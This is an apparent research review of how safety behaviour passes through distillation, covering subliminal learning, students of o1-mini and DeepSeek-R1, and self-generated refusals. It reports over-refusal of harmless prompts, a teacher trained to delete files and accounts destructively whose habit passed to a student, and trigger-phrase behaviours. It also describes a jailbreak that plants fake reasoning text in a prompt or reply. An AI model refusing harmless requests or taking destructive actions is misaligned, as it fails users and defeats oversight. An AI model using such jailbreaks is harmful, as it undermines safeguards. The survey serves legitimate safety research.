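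The dilemma pairs raised harm avoidance by 8 to 27 points and left HarmBench scores almost unchanged. A model's choices in workplace dilemmas can therefore improve with almost no change in how often it refuses harmful requests.

### Subliminal learning and matched models

The best-known precedent is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than these numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before the training.

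Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and they gave a mathematical explanation. If both start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, which can make it behave more like the teacher on unrelated subjects. Granite and Qwen start from different weights, so this argument gives no reason to expect Granite to copy Qwen.

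Later work shows that a match between teacher and student models helps but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small base models through number lists. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, and the median rise in its probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, the share was 19% and the median rise was 0.8 points. Science answers are far more varied than number lists, which may be why the Qwen teachers influenced unrelated students so strongly.

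Harmful behaviour has passed between model families in an earlier experiment. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts too readily. They trained a Qwen student on the teacher's plans for safe tasks, after removing every plan that mentioned deletion. In ambiguous situations, the student chose a destructive action 16.2% of the time before training and averaged 25.5% after it. The three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so a single run could have shown either a rise or a fall.

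The training method may also matter. Tang and Yen trained only a small set of added weights. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained the whole network instead, though Tang, Anand and Paulo did observe it with full training in a very small model. Nobody has yet repeated the science-question experiment with full training.

### Whether refusals pass in the same way

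The teacher's attitude had no consistent effect on refusals on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. The teachers themselves barely differed on these benchmarks, so the results don't show whether refusals can pass through harmless data. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher gave harmful answers to 5.5% of HarmBench's requests, and the harm-avoiding one to 5.0%. On SORRY-Bench, the rates were 30.7% and 31.4%.

The students' changes from their starting models give a few hints. The table shows the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the students fulfilled before and after training with the unmodified teachers. The Qwen teacher fulfilled 29.1% and the Mistral teacher 54.3%.

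| Student | Before training | After the Qwen teacher | After the Mistral teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 68.0% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7% | 24.6% | 25.0% |

Ministral seems to have learned some refusals from the stricter teacher, since it became safer only with that one. Granite doesn't seem to have, because it improved just as much with a teacher that fulfilled many more harmful requests than Granite did. Qwen2.5-7B became less safe with both teachers. The experiment had no students trained on human-written answers to the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes came from the teachers.

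*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* describes a more direct test. The researchers weakened the internal refusal signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by varying amounts and had them answer harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. When the signal was weakened most, the Llama teacher gave harmful answers to 97% of 100 JailbreakBench prompts, and its student did so for 33%. The figures for Qwen were 92% and 60%. Control students, trained on the unweakened teachers' answers to the same kind of prompts, gave harmful answers to 2% for Llama and 6% for Qwen.

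So a teacher that has lost refusals can weaken a student's refusals through harmless answers, at least when the two are the same model. Weakening the teacher's refusals more mildly had less effect on Llama, whose student gave harmful answers only 5% of the time when the teacher did so 45% of the time. The researchers did not disturb the teachers in a random direction for comparison, so some of the damage may come from training on unusual text in general. They also tested only whether students lose refusals, and a student that starts with few might not gain any from a strict teacher's harmless answers.

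These experiments show that data without harmful prompts still passes on some of the teacher's attitude to harm, and that a careless teacher can make the student worse. They contradict the broadest form of the missing-prompts claim, that a student learns nothing about how its teacher handles harm unless the data contains harmful prompts.

The narrower claim, that students need examples to learn which requests to refuse, still stands. A student that has picked up only a general reluctance to cause harm has not learned where its teacher draws the line between a question about pesticides and one about nerve agents. Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions has also been harder to pass on. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, the password refusals did not pass to the student through written answers. Dang and colleagues found the same for a habit of deleting things only after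 a trigger phrase, though their teacher had learned the habit imperfectly.

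## Teaching refusals with 28,000 harmful prompts: an attempt that backfired

Students may lack safeguards because their training data lacks harmful prompts. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious remedy by training students on a safe teacher's answers to about 28,000 such prompts. None of the three main students became reliably safer, and one became about four times as likely to give a harmful answer.

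### What the students learned from o1-mini

The prompts came from XSafety, a safety test with 200 prompts in each of 14 categories, each translated into ten languages. Seven categories cover typical safety problems, six contain adversarial instructions and one tests common sense about safety, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues sent the prompts to o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and trained three instruct models on its raw answers. They made two passes over the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

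They tested the students on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labelled every answer safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means garbled or irrelevant. The attack success rate counts only unsafe answers. The table groups languages by how much training text exists in them, as high (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium (Arabic, Korean and Thai) or low (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). English counts only towards the overall rate.

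| Model | Version | Overall | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | teacher | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | before training | 12.5% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | after training | 13.9% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | before training | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | after training | 21.6% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | before training | 5.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
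| Qwen3-8B | after training | 8.3% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 14.1% |

A perfect copy of o1-mini would have scored 3.1%. Gemma instead went from about 160 harmful answers out of 3,150 to about 680.

The table shows one training run per student. Gemma's was the worst of its five runs, which averaged 19.7%, so its typical rise was closer to 15 points than 16.6. Qwen averaged 8.6% over five runs. Llama's four runs gave 13.9%, 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0%, an average just below its starting rate. The claim that every student became less safe therefore holds for only two of the three. However, Llama's share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% in three of its four runs, because more answers were invalid.

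Some of Qwen's rise in harmful answers may reflect better Swahili, since a model must be able to write the language to give dangerous advice in it. Before training, Qwen gave invalid answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts. That share then fell by about ten points, while harmful answers rose by a similar amount.

The rate also rose in larger student models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B. It rose from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B, a difference of 27 prompts that could be chance.

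### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues blame copied weaknesses, lost safety training and what they call "boundary" refusals. They ran an experiment only on the boundary refusals.

According to the argument about copied weaknesses, o1-mini sometimes answers harmfully, and students may pick up and amplify these failures. The researchers support this with studies of how bias spreads from teachers to students. Copying alone cannot explain Gemma's result because o1-mini was safer than Gemma to begin with, so Gemma would have had to amplify o1-mini's failures a lot.

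The researchers think the most important cause was the loss of earlier safety training. o1-mini reasons before it answers, but the students were trained only on its finished replies. In the researchers' view, the students learned what a refusal looks like but not what makes a request harmful, and the training overwrote what they already knew. The researchers cite as evidence that all three students also got worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

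Boundary refusals are safe answers that discuss a sensitive subject closely. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment and explained why nobody can separate them from his crimes. The Gemma student answered in a similar tone but went on to list his ideas and why they had appealed to Germans. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Gemma-3-12B, sort all of o1-mini's answers, and it labelled 57.2% simple refusals, 33.1% boundary refusals and 9.7% neither. The researchers then trained new students on the simple refusals alone.

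| Student | Measure | Before training | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | attack success | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | attack success | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | attack success | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

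Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. The maths scores hardly recovered. Llama was safest when its maths score was lowest, so the drop in maths is poor evidence that forgetting caused the loss of safety.

The new training set left out the boundary refusals, but it also left out the answers labelled "neither", a category that includes harmful and irrelevant replies. If those answers had made the earlier student worse, removing copied weaknesses would explain the improvement just as well. The new set was also smaller, with 16,115 examples instead of 28,190, so the student got less training. Training three more students could separate these explanations: one without the boundary refusals, one without the "neither" answers and one without 12,000 randomly chosen examples.

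The safer scores may also hide over-refusal. Nearly every remaining example was a plain refusal, and the researchers did not test harmless requests that sound harmful. The students still solved most maths problems, so they weren't refusing everything, but they might have refused a harmless question such as how to kill weeds.

The paper relies on *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) for the idea that boundary examples are dangerous. He and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's refusals, and many were lists or maths questions. But they removed typical safety refusals from their data before the search, so their results are not evidence about careful answers to sensitive questions.

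### Weak points in the design

All the students already had safety training, so they could become much less safe but only slightly safer. Perfect imitation would have improved Gemma by only 1.9 points. The study also lacks a control group trained on harmless answers. Training on such answers was enough to weaken refusals in experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, so some of the harm here may come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the prompts were about.

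Light-weight training does not seem to be the cause. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, the attack success rate was 19.8%, almost the same as the average of the light-weight runs. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes gave no net improvement either.

The prompt mix had almost no ordinary instructions, unlike the mix in the Alpaca experiments, where students kept their general abilities. The missing instructions might explain the lower maths scores, but a surplus of harmful prompts should make a student refuse too much, not too little.

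A more likely problem is that in a third of the examples the teacher, o1-mini, engaged with a prompt that sounded dangerous. o1-mini could limit its answers to what was safe, but a student with 2 billion parameters may have learned to engage with such prompts without learning that limit. That would explain why the training harmed Gemma-2-2B most and why simple refusals did less harm, though nobody has tested this directly.

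The test prompts also differed from the training prompts, since six of the ten test languages were absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues say this only of Swahili and Javanese, but XSafety also lacks Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai. Each language group in the first table contains one language from the training data and two new ones, so the averages cannot show whether training on a language helped. In one Korean example, o1-mini refused to answer a question about sending anthrax by post, while the Llama student responded with advice to wear gloves.

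All the reported safety results come from MultiJail. Without results on XSafety prompts not used in training, it is unclear whether the students failed to learn o1-mini's refusals or learned them but failed to apply them to MultiJail's prompts.

### The same prompts with another teacher

Qin and colleagues used XSafety prompts too, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and also tested on MultiJail. They told their teacher model, GPT-4o, to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why. In this table, both unsafe and invalid answers count as failures. The last two columns show scores on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

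| Student | Failures before | Failures after | MMMLU before | MMMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 8.5% | 48.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 17.1% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 15.6% | 58.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 26.0% | 32.1% | 24.0% |

By the same count, Llama-3-8B went from 22.7% to an average of 26.6% in the o1-mini experiment. The same student, trained on prompts from the same source, therefore got slightly worse with o1-mini as its teacher but improved greatly with the other teacher. The instruction to refuse probably helped, but Qin and colleagues also trained all the weights, at lower learning rates, so the teacher may not explain all of the improvement.

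The successful training also lowered Llama-3-8B's MMMLU score to below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and it may have been refusing exam questions.

A method that needed no outside teacher worked much better. Qin and colleagues gave a model each harmful prompt in both English and the target language and told it to reason in English before answering. They then trained a copy to give the same answers from the target-language prompt alone. Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell to 2.9%, while its MMMLU score stayed at 46.6%. The method still needed the harmful prompts, but the model could already refuse in English, so training didn't require another company's answers.

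### Earlier attempts to copy refusals

Two years earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, had compared a teacher's refusals with a student's own. They gave 510 harmful prompts to nine models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused the most, at 94.5%, and 93% of its replies began with one of three phrases. Li and colleagues concluded that uniform refusals make a model safer. Their figures offer limited support for this, since Vicuna-13B refused less often than GPT-3.5 even though its openings were more uniform.

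They then trained each of three students on 50 of Claude's answers. They trained other copies of each student on 50 of its own safe answers, edited to open with a fixed phrase such as "I apologize". The ranges in the table cover three such phrases.

| Student | Refusals before | Own answers, reworded | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.7% | 86.7–88.4% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.7% | 86.7–88.6% | 92.9% |
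| Llama-3-8B | 85.5% | 89.8–91.0% | 92.8% |

For Llama, putting a new opening phrase on its own answers produced more than half of the gain. Claude's answers clearly helped the Vicuna models more.

Li and colleagues used only prompts that both Claude and the student had already answered safely, so the students saw no examples of requests they had wrongly accepted. The students seem to have become more likely to refuse in general. This could include refusing harmless requests, which the study did not test.

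### Teaching the reasoning behind a refusal

If students of o1-mini copied only the surface of its refusals, training them on a teacher's reasoning should help. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies such a method. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, writes out its reasoning and then answers. A moderation classifier helps filter the results. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory.

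The training prompts came from a collection of 41,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with six instruct models as students (0.5 to 14 billion). Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. This gap between teacher and student remained after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

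The filter may be part of the reason, since it should have removed most of a teacher's unsafe answers before the student was trained on them. A teacher's size mattered more for general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on maths and knowledge tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

The method did make students more resistant to jailbreaks. In one test, another model attacked each student for up to eight rounds, rewording its request as it went. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 18% for a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters and from 88% to 68% for a Llama student with 1 billion. The written reasoning may explain the improvement, but these students were also trained on filtered answers and harmless prompts, which the students of o1-mini lacked. Nobody has compared students trained on the same filtered answers with and without the reasoning.

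Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe answers to the student's starting model. When a student answered harmfully, its word probabilities and internal state were closer to those of the starting model than when it answered safely. The researchers therefore picked, from eight answers to each prompt, the one least like the starting model. On three sets of harmful prompts, this cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% relative to its previous level, whereas picking at random made little difference. But habits left over from the starting model cannot explain the unsafe answers of the Gemma student of o1-mini, because its starting model was much safer than the student.

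### What coverage needs besides harmful prompts

XSafety gave the students of o1-mini far more harmful prompts than ShareGPT or Alpaca contains, so including many such prompts is not enough, and the answers matter too. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, were much stricter about the answers than Zhang and colleagues. They kept a refusal only if two moderation classifiers classified it as safe, and all 1,200 refusals they checked by hand were valid.

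They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal signal other developers had removed, and used direct preference optimisation to train them to favour refusals over harmful answers. Training in 12 European languages cut the average attack success rate from 59% to 3.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 0.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Because this method also shows the model which answers to avoid, the results may not apply to plain imitation.

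The prompts should also resemble those the student will receive in use, including in language. After training in English alone, the larger model still answered 9.1% of harmful prompts in six less common languages, such as Latvian and Slovenian. After training in all 12 languages, it answered 0.8%. The smaller model did slightly better with English alone, answering 3.3%, compared with 6.0% after training in all 12. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so some of the larger model's improvement may come from the extra data.

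Students probably also need harmless prompts that look harmful, as Bianchi and colleagues suspected. Krasnodębska and colleagues paired every training prompt with a refusal, so their data had none. Researchers could repeat the o1-mini experiment with a few thousand of these prompts in the training data and XSTest among the tests, to see whether a student can learn to refuse the anthrax question and still answer the one about weeds.

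## The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller student models trained on similar reasoning. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it could have used any prompts to train the students, but it chose mostly maths and code. It later trained R1 to avoid harmful answers but did not do the same for the students.

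*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training. A later version appeared in Nature as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement that breaks down the data. DeepSeek clarified its account of the data and of safety after comments from peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What the 800,000 examples contained

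DeepSeek counts 804,745 examples. The last column of the table multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |

Supervised fine-tuning scores every word, so the general examples probably had much less influence than their number suggests. They include creative writing, role-play, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek lists no category for harmful prompts or refusals.

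The training data may still have included safety examples. DeepSeek took part of the general data from the fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-V3, its earlier assistant, and does not say whether that part contained any. If 1% of the general examples were refusals, the small models were trained on about 1,800 of them. That is more than the 500 to 1,000 that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient for direct harmful requests, but only 0.2% of the full dataset.

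The reasoning examples almost certainly contained no refusals, because DeepSeek had a model answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers.

### A teacher that had not finished its safety training

R1 and its students share part of their history. DeepSeek trained R1 in this order:

1. It fine-tuned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
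2. It applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The rewards at this stage were mainly for correct solutions.
3. It had the resulting model write the reasoning examples, and added the general ones to make the set of 800,000.
4. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on that set.
5. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 included general prompts and rewards for being helpful and harmless.

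The small models were trained on the data from step 3, so they copied the reasoning of a model that had not yet had the harmlessness training in step 5. DeepSeek describes the examples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", but an earlier version of that model generated them, with DeepSeek-V3 contributing to the general examples.

DeepSeek had harmful prompts and used them to train R1. Its general prompts for reinforcement learning included 12,000 meant to test harmlessness. It rewarded safe answers using a model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. As far as its description shows, DeepSeek did not use this material to train the students.

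R1 is in effect a seventh model trained on the 800,000 examples, and the only one that received safety training afterwards. Testing R1's safety just before step 5 would therefore give a good idea of what the students missed. DeepSeek published that version's scores on about 20 benchmarks, none of which measures safety.

The finished R1 was not a very safe teacher either. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to cybercrime, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak texts.

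| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The external filter in DeepSeek's online service compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. People who download R1 or a student don't get this filter, and DeepSeek advises them to build their own. The other companies' models may have been tested with filters, but comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is fair because both started from the same base model and the table gives results for both without a filter.

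On HarmBench, R1 without the filter handled 58% of prompts safely when the judge saw only its final answer, but 35% when the judge also read its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67%. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. But R1's reasoning often contained unsafe material that its final answer left out, and the distilled models had learned to reason in the same style.

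DeepSeek could have added the 12,000 harmful prompts to the students' data, but it would have needed to screen the answers. Unfiltered answers from R1 would have included many bad ones, and the version that generated the reasoning data may have been worse.

### Five base models and one instruct model

The supplement also lists the model that each student started from.

| Student | Starting model | Type |
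|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct |

DeepSeek trained the small models with supervised fine-tuning, going through the data two or three times, and left reinforcement learning to other researchers. It reports these models' scores in maths, science and programming, but its published safety tests cover only R1.

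Outside researchers have tested the distilled models, usually by comparing each with an instruct model of the same family and size. But five of the six started from a base model, not an instruct model. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 60% of harmful requests, the instruct version to 20%, and the distilled model to 70%. Comparing the distilled model with the instruct model suggests that distillation raised the rate by 50 points, when it actually raised it by 10. The other 40 points come from safety training that the instruct model received and the distilled model never had.

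Comparing the distilled model with an instruct model still helps someone choose which of the two to deploy, but it can't show how the reasoning data changed the distilled model.

### Results under attack

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test, of 32 open models on AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT (another set of harmful prompts). SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT came with 56 kinds of jailbreak.

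They also added text that imitates the start of a model's reasoning. For a request about burglary, it might read "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to break into a house." One attack put this text at the end of the user's prompt, and the other put it at the start of the model's own reply, which an attacker can easily do with a downloaded model.

Li and colleagues conclude that distillation causes a "systematic degradation of safety alignment", and they rank the R1 students among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families. Their results for individual students vary more. When the attack text was in the prompt, the 32B Qwen student resisted better than its base model, and the 7B and 14B Qwen students improved negligibly. All three tended to be easier to attack than their base models when the attack text was at the start of the reply, which the researchers attribute to the students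 being more ready to follow a line of reasoning.

The 70B Llama student did much worse. With the attack text in the prompt, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the instruct model. Li and colleagues identify the instruct model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while DeepSeek says it used Llama-3.3 for the student. This mismatch could explain the 50-point gap only if the two versions differed enormously in safety.

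This student was also the only one of the six that started with a developer's safety training. The pattern matches the Dolly experiments, in which training on harmless data weakened refusals that instruct models already had. One model is weak evidence, especially since it is also the largest of the six, but it is the only R1 student in which such a loss could appear.

The scoring slightly favours models that don't reason. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, so a reasoning model had two chances to be marked unsafe. In four other reasoning models, tested on SORRY-Bench without an added attack, an average of 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, and counting the reasoning as well raised this to 16.3%. An effect of that size could explain small differences between a student and its starting model, but not the Llama result.

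In May 2025, DeepSeek released another student model, distilled from an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B. With a stronger version of the attack text in the prompt, it gave unsafe responses to 9.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. With the text at the start of the reply instead, the rates were 37.3% for the student and 36.5% for Qwen3-8B. The student was safer under the first attack and about the same under the second, which does not clearly show a systematic decline in safety.

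### Results that depend on the measure

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the original students with instruct models. The students were the Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and the Llama model with 8 billion. The paper scored only the final answers. Lower is better in the table unless marked otherwise, except in the first row.

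| Measure | Instruct models | R1 students |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely (higher is better) | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity of continued text | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements (higher is better) | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to give a moral judgement | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private details leaked after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 49.7% |

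In the privacy test, the prompt contained the personal details of several people, such as their email addresses, and then asked for one of those details. The students leaked less under every condition and refused more often. They also declined to judge a third of the harmless moral questions, although some of these apparent refusals may have been long answers that lacked the required verdict.

The distilled models refused more often than the instruct models in two tests, but far less often when the request was harmful. A general loss of refusals would not produce this pattern, which fits better with models that have had little training on when to refuse.

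The fall from 80% to 20% is the study's most striking result and the one most affected by the choice of baseline. All four students started as base models, although Kini and colleagues describe distillation as converting an instruct model into a reasoning model and call their instruct models "matched" baselines. For instance, they compared the 1.5B student, which started as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

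The privacy gains have the same problem. A student that leaks less than an instruct model has not necessarily improved, because its base model may also have leaked less than the instruct model.

The study measures "drift" as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each student and its instruct model. On prompts that test toxicity with neutral instructions, the divergence was 357 for the 1.5B student, compared with 23 between the ordinary Qwen base model and its instruct version. The student and the instruct model therefore behave very differently on these prompts, but the divergence does not measure how far distillation moved the student, because distillation did not start from the instruct model.

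Running the same harmful requests on the four base models would mostly settle whether distillation made the students less safe. If the base models also scored about 20%, distillation did not make the students less safe, and their low scores came from a lack of safety training. If the base models scored 50%, training on harmless reasoning data had removed refusals learned in pretraining. The second result is quite possible, because *base llms refuse too* reports refusals in plain LLaMA.

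### Other models trained on reasoning traces

Many developers now train models, such as the well-known s1.1 models, on reasoning traces, which are written solutions that include the intermediate thinking. Kini and colleagues surveyed developers' own reports and found no safety tests for s1.1, DeepScaleR or Qwen3. They say DeepSeek tested the small models distilled from R1, but DeepSeek's published safety results are for R1 itself.

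Kini and colleagues tested three s1.1 models, which they describe as converted from instruct models. Their average toxicity score was 41.9%, compared with 17.7% for the instruct models. Even after being shown examples of refusal, the s1.1 models leaked private details 82.7% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the instruct models. The models distilled from R1 did much better on both measures.

These results may reflect damage to the models more than missing safety examples. The s1.1 models also refused 83% of harmless moral questions and correctly answered almost none of the factual questions about news from 2023. A model that has trouble with short factual questions could fail a privacy test for many reasons. Kini and colleagues did not give the s1.1 models the harmful requests that they gave to the R1 students, so the study doesn't show whether these traces weakened refusals.

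Other researchers have built reasoning datasets for safety. SafeChain contains safe answers with structured reasoning, and STAR-1 has 1,000 selected examples in which a teacher model reasons from a written policy. Both datasets supply the missing harmful and adversarial prompts, but their answers come from a larger outside model and may be unlike anything the student model would write.

### Letting the student write its own refusals

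In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to repair reasoning models without an outside teacher. They had the student itself answer the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain. Before the harmful prompts only, they placed an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."

The researchers then removed any answer that the Llama Guard classifier labeled unsafe. They trained the student on the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction so that it would learn to refuse from the prompt alone. They updated only a small set of added weights.

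The mathematical argument for this concerns how far training has to move the student. For a given prompt, let α be the probability that the student's answer passes the filter. Let p be the student's distribution over all its answers, and p⁺ the same distribution restricted to those that pass. For any distribution r over passing answers:

divergence of r from p = −ln α + divergence of r from p⁺

If the student answers a prompt safely 20% of the time, the first term is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. This term is the same for any training data made only of safe answers. The second term is zero only if those answers have the same distribution as the student's own safe answers. A teacher that words its refusals differently from the student therefore increases the total, regardless of the teacher's size or the quality of its refusals.

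ThinkSafe doesn't reach zero either, because telling the student to refuse changes which safe answers it prefers. Lee and colleagues write the teacher's average divergence minus ThinkSafe's as:

(1 − λ) · G_b + λ · (G_h − H)

Here λ is the share of harmful prompts, G_b and G_h are the teacher's extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and H is the extra divergence caused by the instruction. ThinkSafe stays closer to the original student whenever the total is positive, which is likely unless the instruction badly distorts the refusals. The researchers note that a smaller divergence does not guarantee better performance, so the evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

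They tested it on Qwen3 models and on R1 students with up to 8 billion parameters, and report substantially better safety with competitive reasoning for the R1 students. The table shows results for two Qwen3 models. WildJailbreak is another set of harmful prompts, and the reasoning score is an average over four maths and science tests.

| Model | Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning |
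|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 68.4% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | SafeChain | 58.6% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | STAR-1 | 56.6% | 38.0% | 50.6% | 22.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 38.0% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SafeChain | 47.3% | 57.5% | 43.9% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
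| Qwen3 1.7B | STAR-1 | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

The comparison with SafeChain is the most informative, because ThinkSafe used its prompts and the same number of passes. With the outside teacher's answers, harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose in both models, from 8.3% to 41.2% in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Something similar happened to the students of o1-mini. With the student's own answers, prompts from the same source made both models in the table much safer and lowered their reasoning scores by about a point or less.

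The answers differed in more than who wrote them, because ThinkSafe's instruction also required a refusal to every harmful prompt. A fairer test would give an outside teacher the same instruction and put its answers through the same filter. STAR-1 is a partial check, since its teacher reasoned from a policy. Its results were much closer to ThinkSafe's, and slightly better on StrongREJECT for the 1.7B model, but it caused more over-refusal.

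Lee and colleagues also tried DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse without reasoning. It cut the 1.7B model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 5.8%, but the model then refused 61.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Reasoning about each prompt apparently helped the ThinkSafe students tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though their training data also contained ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

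The R1 students that ThinkSafe improved all started as base models, yet they could write refusals good enough to learn from when an instruction labeled the prompt as harmful. This suggests that they lacked practice in deciding when to refuse more than they lacked the ability to refuse. They also improved without R1's own refusals.

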